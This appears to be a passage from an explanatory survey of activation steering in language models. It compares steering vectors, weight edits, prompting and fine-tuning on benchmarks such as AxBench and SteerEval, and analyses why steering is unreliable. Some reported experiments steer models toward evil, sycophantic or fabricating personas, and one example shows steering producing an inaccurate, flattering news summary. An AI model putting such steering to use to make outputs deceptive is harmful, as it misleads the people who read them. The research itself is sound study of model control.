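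### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model

In November 2026, a weight edit that drew wide attention turned out to be a form of steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, better at math without training it. Astra could run code on the weights and use up to 50 forward passes, each running the small model on a batch of texts or problems. The prompt mentioned that the model might get stuck in loops but did not suggest a fix. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 percent of the model's answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, usually because the model was repeating itself.

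In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a passage of productive reasoning with a looping version of it. The difference between the two groups' mean activations at one layer, scaled to length 1, gave a loop direction *u*.

Astra then edited the MLP output matrices in layers 15 and 19. An MLP's output is a sum of the matrix's columns *w*ⱼ, each multiplied by one of the internal numbers *a*ⱼ. Astra changed the columns by

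*w*ⱼ → *w*ⱼ − α(*u*·*w*ⱼ)*u*

If α is 1 and the edit covers every column, this is the projection described above. At a higher α the edit reverses the component instead of removing it. A column that used to add 1 unit of the loop direction adds −5 units when α is 6. Astra tried several versions on practice problems, on which the unedited model scored about 9 percent and a control edit along a random direction scored 12.5 percent:

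| Columns edited in each layer | α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| All 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| All 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

The final edit used the 64 columns in each layer that added most to the loop direction on looping text, and it changed 0.016 percent of the model's weights. The score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell to 33 percent. Scores also rose on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 13.8 to 67.1 percent, and on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, from 21.0 to 62.3 percent.

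Takehi and colleagues presented this as a model "natively" editing weights. *A Closer Look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is a special case of context-dependent steering. Every edited column changes by a multiple of *u*, so at each token the edit adds (*c*·*a*)*u* to the stream, where *c*ⱼ is −α(*u*·*w*ⱼ) for the chosen columns and zero for the rest. The more active those columns are, the harder the edit pushes the model away from looping. This view led Wang and colleagues to keep the direction *u* but train *c*, which they call a sensing vector, and the edit became more effective.

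Barry independently reached the same formula and replaced Astra's roughly eight-hour search for *c* with an optimization that took a few minutes. The optimization searched for the smallest *c* that pushed looping tokens away from *u* while barely moving productive ones. With 8 columns per layer instead of 64, Barry's edit scored 51.7 percent on MATH-500, compared with 50.9 percent for Astra's edit in the same test. Barry also reports that a steering vector has the same effect.

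The two analyses differ on how much Astra's short invented texts mattered. Wang and colleagues found them a substantially more effective source for the direction than the model's real output. When Barry built a direction from the model's own looping and productive text, the MATH-500 score fell only from 51.7 to 47.8 percent, and the IFEval score rose slightly.

The gain is also less impressive than it first appears. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent rerun in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52 percent on MATH-500 with its long "thinking" mode off, the default setting. The edit thus mostly removed a fault that was hiding an ability the model already had. Astra raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that each budget had only one run,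 and that a run with 25 forward passes reached just 14.1 percent on MATH-500. Astra's success at 50 passes may therefore be partly luck.

### What a prompt does to later activations

A prompt reaches later tokens through attention. An attention head outputs a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Let *o*_text be the output it would give without the instruction, *o*_prompt the average over the instruction's tokens alone, and *g* the share of attention that goes to the instruction. Then the new output is

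(1 − *g*)*o*_text + *g* *o*_prompt = *o*_text + *g*(*o*_prompt − *o*_text)

The last term is the shift that the prompt causes. Its size depends on *g*, which the head calculates from the current token's own activation. Suppose that *o*_prompt − *o*_text is (3, 4, 0), the toy formality vector. When the chatbot is choosing a greeting, the head might give half its attention to the instruction, for a shift of (1.5, 2, 0). In the middle of "within 30 days", it might give 2 percent, for a shift of (0.06, 0.08, 0). A plain steering vector at a strength of 1 would add (3, 4, 0) in both places. In a real model, *o*_prompt and *o*_text also vary from token to token, so the direction of the shift changes too.

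It is possible to write a prompt's effect as a weight change too. If the prompt shifts the input of some matrix *W* from *x* to *x* + δ, then

*W*(*x* + δ) = (*W* + *Wδx*ᵀ/‖*x*‖²)*x*

The added matrix again has rank one, but it depends on *x* and δ, so it differs for every token. Heyman and Vandeputte cite work by Dherin and colleagues showing that prompting, steering and lightweight fine-tuning can all be expressed as low-rank weight changes. Fine-tuning makes one lasting change, while a prompt in effect makes a new one at each token.

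### Distilling a prompt into a steering vector

Heyman and Vandeputte use this difference to explain why steering often does worse than prompting. They take a reply that a model wrote when given an instruction, run it through the model with and without the instruction, and subtract the activations to get the exact shift the instruction caused at each token. When the instruction was to be sycophantic, the shift was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

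A prompt would be equivalent to a fixed steering vector if it shifted the activations in the same direction and by the same amount at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps the direction fixed but lets the size vary. At each token, it calculates a strength from the activation *h* as max(0, *w*·*h* + *b*) and multiplies a trained vector by it. One version of the training adjusts *w*, *b* and the vector to match the steered activations to the prompted ones as closely as possible. Another adjusts them to make the prompted reply as probable as possible.

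The tests covered three personality traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The table shows an automatic judge's scores for how strongly the replies showed each trait. Each method was adjusted so that its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. All the trained methods in the table learned to match the activations produced by prompting.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
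|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength by token adds 9 to 25 points when the method steers one layer, but fixed vectors do about as well when it steers every layer. Much of the improvement therefore comes from learning to imitate the prompt and from steering every layer. Measurements of the activations support this. A single fixed vector leaves the activations at its layer further from the prompted ones than no steering does, though later layers partly correct this. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onward, applying PSR at every layer matched the prompted activations more closely than a differently worded prompt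 for the same trait did.

On the AxBench benchmark, where scores run from 0 to 2, PSR at every layer scored 0.87 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.12 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. On the smaller model, PSR also made answers noticeably less relevant to the question.

Formatting instructions were harder to imitate. On these IFEval tasks, the every-layer version trained to make prompted replies probable scored 61 to 72 percent across four models, compared with 62 to 86 percent for prompting. For several types of instruction, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that a single direction is not enough. Some instructions also include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector cannot represent. Combining a prompt with one-layer PSR worked better than either alone, scoring 83 to 93 percent, though some models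 became less coherent.

### Steering a single token

A prompt appears once and keeps influencing the reply because later tokens attend to it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask whether steering can work the same way. They prove that, for one attention head, changing an existing token's activation can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt.

The steered token has to stand in for both tokens. Suppose a head gives the question's last token a weight of 1 and would give the added token a weight of 3. After steering, the question's last token must receive a weight of 4 and pass on a mixture of one quarter its own information and three quarters the added token's. Moving its activation three quarters of the way toward the added token's activation produces this mixture. A second adjustment brings the weight to 4 by moving the activation in a direction that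 affects how much attention the token receives but not the information it passes on. The proof requires that such a direction exists.

The result holds for one attention head and one later token, with the rest of the context fixed. The match stays exact for other tokens as long as their queries, which determine where they attend, don't differ from that token's query along one or two particular directions. If they do, the error grows at most in proportion to the difference. Imitating more prompt tokens adds constraints and generally makes the match worse, both in the theory and in Zhu and Zhu's measurements. Zhu and Zhu do not show that steering can match a prompt across a whole model.

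They also tested a practical version called prefix steering, which adds an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the prompt, sometimes continues for a few more tokens, and then stops. Ye and colleagues found some of their best steering directions at that same last token. On four models and five tasks, steering only that token often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply and did less damage to general abilities. It also worked for controlling the format of a final answer that followed long reasoning. The steering had ended long before that answer, so only the altered token and the text written since could carry the effect.

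### Prompts and vectors as changes of belief

Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare the two methods by their effect on behavior. They treat a model as having a degree of belief that some concept applies, for example that this is a conversation in which replies are formal. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept. Steering changes the model's prior belief, the one it starts from. If *p* is the probability of the behavior, the model is

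log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *k* + *sm* + γ*N*^(1−α)

where *k* sets the starting point, *m* is the steering strength, *s* is how much each unit of it counts, *N* is the number of examples, and γ and α describe how quickly evidence builds up.

With invented values of *k* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model is formal 2 percent of the time without examples and needs 16 examples to reach 50 percent. Steering that adds 2 to the right side cuts this to 4 examples. Without any examples, the same steering only raises the probability from 2 to 12 percent. The same vector can look weak or strong depending on how close the prompt has brought the model to 50 percent.

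Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and two models of similar size. The probability of the behavior followed an S-shaped curve as they added examples, and steering shifted the curve, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicted behavior at steering strengths they had not used to fit it. It describes when behavior changes, but doesn't identify which activations carry the belief.

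### Which differences are mathematical

Some differences between the methods remain however well a developer applies them. A fixed vector moves every activation at a layer in the same direction and by the same amount. A rank-one weight change can vary the amount but not the direction. General fine-tuning and prompts can vary both, though a prompt can do so only in ways that some text can produce through the model's existing weights. Software can also steer one token and then stop, while a changed bias acts on every token the model reads or writes.

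How developers find the change is a practical matter. They can train a steering vector by gradient descent, as they would train weights, and they can make a weight change by subtraction or, like Astra, by hand.

The difference in reversibility is also mostly practical, since a developer can undo even a steering vector merged into the bias by subtracting it. Ablation is an exception because multiplying the weights by *P* deletes a component, which the developer can restore only with a copy of what the edit removed.

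Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software, calls steering a "middle class" idea, because AI companies can train their models instead and most customers can't reach the activations. The identities let people who run open-weight models write a fixed vector or an ablation into the weights and share the result as an ordinary model file. Others can run that file without steering software, and perhaps without knowing the model has been steered.

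## How steering scores against prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector can sometimes match a weight change exactly, and a carefully trained one can imitate a prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues built the AxBench benchmark to test whether a typical vector works as well in practice as a sentence of instructions, because earlier tests covered only a few methods on small, artificial tasks.

### The AxBench comparison

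AxBench uses four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each. The concepts come from the published labels of SAE features and include topics, such as terms related to apple trees, and rules, such as including a telephone number. Each concept has 144 training texts. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote the half that contain the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the other half. The data for one concept cost less than a cent at the prices Wu, Arora and colleagues report.

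The researchers then used each method to work the concept into answers to ten general instructions written without it in mind. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the software placed it before the question. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on five of the general instructions and reported the score on the other five. An automatic judge gave each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score, also from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three.

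The last column gives each method's AUROC on a separate test of detecting the concept in a text. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average steering score | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | – |
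| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| LAT | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Trained fixed vector | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting scored clearly highest, and most of its lead came from results on the larger model. Its score rose by half between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, while the steering methods' scores barely changed. ReFT-r1, which trains one vector to both detect and produce a concept, was the only steering method that scored in the same range as fine-tuning. In concept-by-concept comparisons, difference in means beat the SAE 59 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

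The fine-tuned models learned from only the 72 texts that contained the concept, so the test is weak evidence of what fine-tuning can do with thousands of examples. Wu, Arora and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning on just 20 concepts. They group LoReFT, the runner-up, with fine-tuning, but it leaves the weights alone and applies a small trained edit to the activations of the prompt's tokens. By a broad definition of activation steering, LoReFT is therefore a steering method, though a more flexible one than adding a fixed vector.

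### Why strong steering loses points

For scores *a*, *b* and *c*, the harmonic mean is 3/(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), and it is zero if any of them is zero. Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the question is whether a customer can return some shoes. With invented scores, five possible replies would compare as follows:

| Reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
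|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the returns policy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Explains it with a passing mention of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Half explains it and dwells on the bridge | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Describes the bridge and ignores the shoes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Repeats "bridge" over and over | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

A method earns points only at strengths where the concept appears and the model still answers the question. In AxBench, raising the strength steadily lowered the instruction score for every steering method. At the earlier layers, the concept score also fell once the strength was high enough. If few or no strengths meet both conditions, the method scores close to zero, even if it can easily make the model talk about the concept. An average of 0.239 is roughly what a method would get by scoring 1.5 on one reply in six and 0 on the rest.

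This scoring method is reasonable for a chatbot, since a shop has no use for a reply that ignores the customer, but it is a harsh test of whether a direction has any effect. Golden Gate Claude, for example, would probably have lost many points on instruction following because it brought up the bridge even when it was irrelevant.

### Detecting a concept is easier than causing it

Difference in means had the highest detection score in AxBench, but its steering score was about a quarter of prompting's. One reason for the gap is that a detector can use anything that correlates with the concept. In AxBench's training data, the texts with and without the concept also answer different questions and were written by different models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma. The difference in means includes all of these contrasts. They do little harm when the vector is only used to classify texts, but steering adds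 them all to the activation. Detection was also easy enough that a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914.

The choice of source texts may also have hurt steering's scores. AxBench averages over the tokens of texts that display a concept without any instruction to display it. Ye and colleagues later found that this kind of source worked worst of those they tested.

Heyman and Vandeputte provide the strongest evidence that steering's low scores came from the choice of vector, not from the idea of adding one. They trained a single fixed vector to reproduce the activations that an instruction causes. On the concepts for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, this method scored 0.903, while difference in means scored 0.322. Both methods add one vector at one layer, so the gap comes from how they find the vector. On Gemma-2-2B, the same training helped much less, raising the score from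 0.178 to 0.311.

Training details also affect the scores. The trained fixed vector at the bottom of the AxBench table scored 0.001 and 0.024 on these two sets of concepts. Heyman and Vandeputte's version, which also aimed to make the desired replies probable, scored 0.504 and 0.633. A low rank in AxBench may therefore be due more to one implementation of a method than to the method itself.

### Later methods and the reply on SAEs

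Several groups have since used AxBench to test new methods. Heyman and Vandeputte collected these scores for the layer-20 concepts:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| One vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR at every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On the larger model, a single vector trained with RePS, which learns from preferences between replies, beat a LoRA trained for the same goal. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate an intervention for each request from the user's prompt and a description of the desired change. HyperSteer and PSR both slightly outperformed prompting, so prompting no longer beats all steering methods on AxBench. However, both are much more elaborate than subtracting two averages, and PSR learns by imitating the effect of a prompt.

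*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly defends SAEs, arguing that AxBench underrated them because it relied on feature labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags that people give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched the tag "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag, but not in other posts. They discarded rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then clamped each feature in Gemma-2-9B while the model answered AxBench-style instructions.

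With tags from several of the sites, the SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. The LoRA scores come from AxBench's original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train a LoRA on the new tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the old labels, so the tags are probably easier targets. Easier targets can't explain the whole improvement, because on the concept score alone the SAEs nearly matched prompting, while randomly chosen features with their old labels scored well below it.

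The results for the 50 best matches show that some SAE features steer well, but a developer who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu, Arora and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. The two tests therefore differ less in tuning than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest, although they used more instructions to choose the strength.

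Jørgensen and Hansen noticed that the automatic judge sometimes gave a reply 0 for the concept when it clearly matched the label. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give somewhat higher ratings than the judge on some of the scores, but they did not clearly favor either kind of steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

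### Broad traits and exact wording

AxBench mixes broad and narrow concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates them. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 targets covering personality, sentiment and features of language, each at one of three levels of detail. For example, a broad target is to express autonomy, a more specific one is to express it through self-directed choices, and the narrowest is to include the term "self-authored". An automatic judge scores the concept, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean of the three.

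The table averages the published scores over the three subject areas and over Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| PCA | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Difference in means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

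For broad traits, difference in means did almost as well as a plain prompt, and on Gemma-2-9B it scored slightly higher, 3.00 to 2.96. (The paper's text gives 2.76 for difference in means, which doesn't match its table.) For exact wording, difference in means did hardly better than no steering. RePS kept some control over wording, but less than half as much as prompting.

In the examples that Xu and colleagues examined, stronger steering often failed to produce the required wording, even after the replies had begun to deteriorate. This fits the limits of a fixed vector, since a rule about one term requires a large change at one or two tokens and almost none elsewhere. The training pairs may add to the difficulty. The two texts in each pair have nearly identical wording, so when the target is a single term, the model processes mostly the same content in both.

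Difference in means matched prompting on SteerEval but reached only 30 percent of prompting's score on AxBench's layer-20 concepts, with the same 9-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because AxBench's concepts are mostly narrow. Two other differences probably matter. SteerEval builds the vector from opposite answers to the same question, so the vector picks up fewer unrelated contrasts. Its test questions also suit the trait, and even an unsteered model scores about 1 out of 4. Making a confident answer more confident is easier than getting the Golden Gate Bridge into a reply about shoes. Neither benchmark varies these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

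A shop that wants formal replies might do as well with a simple steering vector as with an instruction, because formality is a broad target. If it also wants every reply to end with its exact returns address, it should use a prompt.

### Combining a vector with a prompt

Developers can combine methods. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering, prompting and the two together on 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, which summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The difference-in-means steering vectors targeted a summary's topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity. The prompts added a short phrase to the summary request, such as an instruction to emphasize positive outcomes.

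The table shows average sentiment for news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where −1 is most negative and 1 is most positive.

| Method | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 |
| Prompt for a positive summary | 0.27 |
| Steering at strength 1 | 0.20 |
| Steering at strength 2 | 0.79 |

Steering could shift sentiment much further than the prompt did, but it made the summaries worse. Above a strength of about 2, they began to repeat themselves. At lower strengths, they often became inaccurate in ways that fit the target sentiment. One article reported criticism of the airline Finnair for wrongly claiming that it did not fly over Ukraine. At a strength of 1.5 toward positive sentiment, the model wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers. This summary would score well on a test that measured only sentiment and fluency.

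In a separate check, an automatic judge rated 250 summaries, steered to be easier to read, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 0.93 without steering to 0.92 at strength 1 and 0.69 at strength 2. Fluency fell from 0.98 to 0.93 and 0.45 at the same strengths. Prompting had little effect on quality.

Combining a prompt with steering gave the strongest control. With Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 moved sentiment by about half a point. Steering alone had the same effect only at a strength of about 1.5, which damaged the text more. At strengths above 1, though, combining the methods also increased the loss of quality. Braun and colleagues conclude that a prompt with moderate steering offers the best trade-off. The combination also did best in Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting tests.

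Braun and colleagues also tried a form of conditional steering that skips any token whose activation is already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the effect, so it was not clearly better than lowering the steering strength.

These results favor steering more than AxBench's do, probably in part because the prompts were weaker. Braun and colleagues added a single fixed phrase, while AxBench had a language model write an instruction for each concept. A better prompt might have shifted sentiment further without steering.

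### What each method costs to run

In *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, who also led the work on AxBench, argues that prompts are already so cheap that the savings from steering rarely matter, although low cost is a common argument for it. Wu compares the methods for a typical 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

A prompt costs memory because the model stores keys and values for every token, so that later tokens can attend to it. It costs computation because each new token has to attend to the prompt as well. A steering vector requires storing one list of numbers and adding it once per token. Wu's formulas give these increases for a total context of 4,096 tokens:

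| Method | Extra memory, as a share of stored keys and values | Extra computation per generated token |
|---|---|---|
| 50-token prompt | 1.2% | 0.014% |
| 400-token prompt | 9.8% | 0.11% |
| Steering vector | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| Rank-8 LoRA on one layer | 0.39% | 0.003% |

The prompt figures differ from those in Wu's text, which gives the memory overhead of a 400-token prompt as less than 5 percent once the context reaches a few thousand tokens. But 400 tokens is 9.8 percent of a 4,096-token context, and less than 5 percent only when the context is longer than 8,000 tokens. Wu's text and table also give different amounts of computation for the same prompt, and neither matches the formula.

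The formula underestimates the computation. It counts only one attention head, with 64 numbers each for keys and values, while a model of this size typically has about 32 heads with 128 each. It also leaves out the MLPs. With both corrections, a 400-token prompt adds about 1.4 percent to the computation for each new token, and a 50-token prompt adds about 0.2 percent.

Wu's main point still holds after these corrections. A short instruction adds very little overhead, and steering saves a noticeable amount of memory only if it replaces a long prompt in a fairly short conversation. A LoRA or a fixed vector can add even less overhead if the developer merges it into the weights, but this is impractical for a provider that has to switch between many versions of a model.

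Steering takes more work to set up. A developer has to collect examples, choose a layer and search for a strength. In AxBench, the judge had to score 70 replies per concept for the strength search, while the prompts needed no search. Wu therefore recommends starting with a prompt, and sees a stronger case for steering where resistance to attack matters more than ease of setup.

### Larger models and longer tasks

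AxBench, SteerEval and most tests of newer methods used open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their results may not hold for larger models, because prompting depends on how well a model follows instructions, which improves with scale. One sign of this is the jump in prompting's AxBench score from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one.

Results on larger models are mixed. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested RePS on Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, using only 100 concepts because of limited computing resources. RePS beat earlier ways of training the same interventions and came closer to prompting, but prompting still did better. Braun and colleagues found that steering gave more control than prompting in small models and about the same in larger ones. Both methods improved with model size, but prompting improved more. Larger models also stayed coherent at steering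 strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones.

Zhu and Zhu compared the methods in October 2026 on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. The best method depended on the task. Prompting worked well for positive sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a math problem in a box. Steering was better at making models refuse harmful requests and at getting the final answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that habit. If that is right, benchmarks that mostly ask a model to add something may miss the cases where steering is most useful. The plain-text result also shows that SteerEval's result on exact wording does not extend to every formatting rule.

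None of these comparisons includes a leading commercial model. Testing one would require the company to cooperate or run the test itself. The tasks also differ greatly from how people now use such models. AxBench stops each reply after 128 tokens. SteerEval covers one target at a time in a single exchange, and Xu and colleagues list long conversations, tool use and combinations of several targets as untested. An AI agent that works on a software project for hours may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. Over that length, an instruction might lose influence and a vector added at every token might do more damage, but these benchmarks measure neither effect.

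## Why steering works on some inputs and fails on others

Scores like those from AxBench and SteerEval are averages over many replies. A steering vector with a good average might help a little on every input, or help a lot on most inputs and backfire on the rest. In the second case, some customers of the shop with the formal chatbot would get more casual replies than without steering.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

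Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this input by input. They made CAA vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, on behaviors such as sycophancy and willingness to accept correction, and applied them to two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Their measure starts from the gap

*m* = score of the answer with the behavior − score of the answer without it

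where the scores are the ones the model computes just before converting them into probabilities. They recorded *m* at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope steerability. If *m* is −1 at a strength of −1, 1 at 0 and 3 at 1, the slope is 2 and the vector works as intended. If *m* falls as the strength rises, the slope is negative, and steering toward the behavior makes it less likely.

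For every behavior, the slopes varied widely across questions, and some were negative. For several behaviors, steering lowered *m* on almost half the questions, even though they came from the same set as the questions used to build the vector. That count includes drops too small to change the model's answer, so it overstates how often a user would notice. In the belief formula from Bigelow and colleagues, a given steering strength adds the same amount to the log-odds of a behavior on every input. But *m* is exactly the log-odds between the two answers, and the same vector changed it by very different amounts on different questions, so the formula can describe the average effect but not the effect on single questions.

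Part of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues shuffled the answers, but some vectors still worked much better when the target answer was A, and others when it was B. Shuffling removes the letter from the average, but later layers can still respond to the vector differently on the two kinds of question. The position and wording of the answers explained much of the variation for some behaviors, but most of it remained unexplained for others.

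The vectors carried over fairly well to changed prompts. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each behavior, either in the system prompt or before the question, and compared how the behaviors ranked by steerability with and without these instructions. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average the vectors had less effect under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. They also tended to carry over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for developers, who usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't normally do.

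### What predicts a reliable vector

Behaviors that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that reliability depends largely on the behavior and the examples of it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted online in February 2026, looks for the cause in the activations used to make each vector. Braun tested 36 sets of questions on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs of examples to make each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions overall, ranging from 3 percent for the most reliable behavior to 50 percent for the least.

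The main predictor is how well the differences within the training pairs agree with one another. In the toy model, two very different sets of pairs can give the same formality vector:

| | First pair's difference | Second pair's difference | Mean | Cosine similarity to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs agree | (4, 5, 0) | (2, 3, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Pairs disagree | (3, 14, 0) | (3, −6, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | 0.91 and −0.45 |

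In the second row, the vector points away from the change that would make the second text formal. When the differences being averaged disagree, their opposing parts cancel, so the vector is also short relative to them. On average, the differences are as long as the vector in the first row and 2.1 times as long in the second. In Braun's data, this ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviors and more than 4 for the least steerable. When the differences agreed more, steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way.

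The second predictor is how clearly the activations with and without the behavior separate along the steering vector. Braun measures this as

*d*′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. If the groups center on 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, *d*′ is 4 and they hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, *d*′ is 1. Many activations without the behavior then already lie beyond the average for activations with it, so no single shift suits them all.

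Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. The evidence fits this, but it also fits the possibility that some of the question sets are confusing or mix several behaviors. A shortage of examples is a less likely cause, because for most behaviors a vector computed from 150 example pairs was almost identical to one computed from 500.

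A developer can calculate the agreement before steering anything, so it is a warning sign that is easy to check. But raising the agreement does not necessarily make steering more reliable. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. When the prompts had an instruction and stopped just before the answer, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs were enough to give an almost stable vector for most behaviors. Yet no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others, and with each kind, between 29 and 43 percent of questions moved the wrong way. An instruction that appears in every example adds the same contrast to every pair, so it can raise agreement without making the behavior easier to steer.

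Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that the source text matters a lot. Both results may hold, because Ye and colleagues judged whole replies while Braun measured the choice of a single answer token. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper on the same experiments as Braun's, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) expect similar results from other methods that add a fixed vector. They are less sure about methods that also multiply the activation by a matrix, which can move different inputs in different directions.

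### Carrying a method over to other models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three published steering methods work across different models, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Unlike CAA, none of them uses contrastive pairs. Two of them try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. For instance, a prompt might list several words with their opposites and then ask for the opposite of a new word. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and the software adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer, which the software substitutes for the activation on a new question without examples.

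The researchers used 11 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation, and compared each vector's accuracy with that of a prompt containing five worked examples. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector reached a given fraction of the prompt's accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
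| Function vector, searched settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

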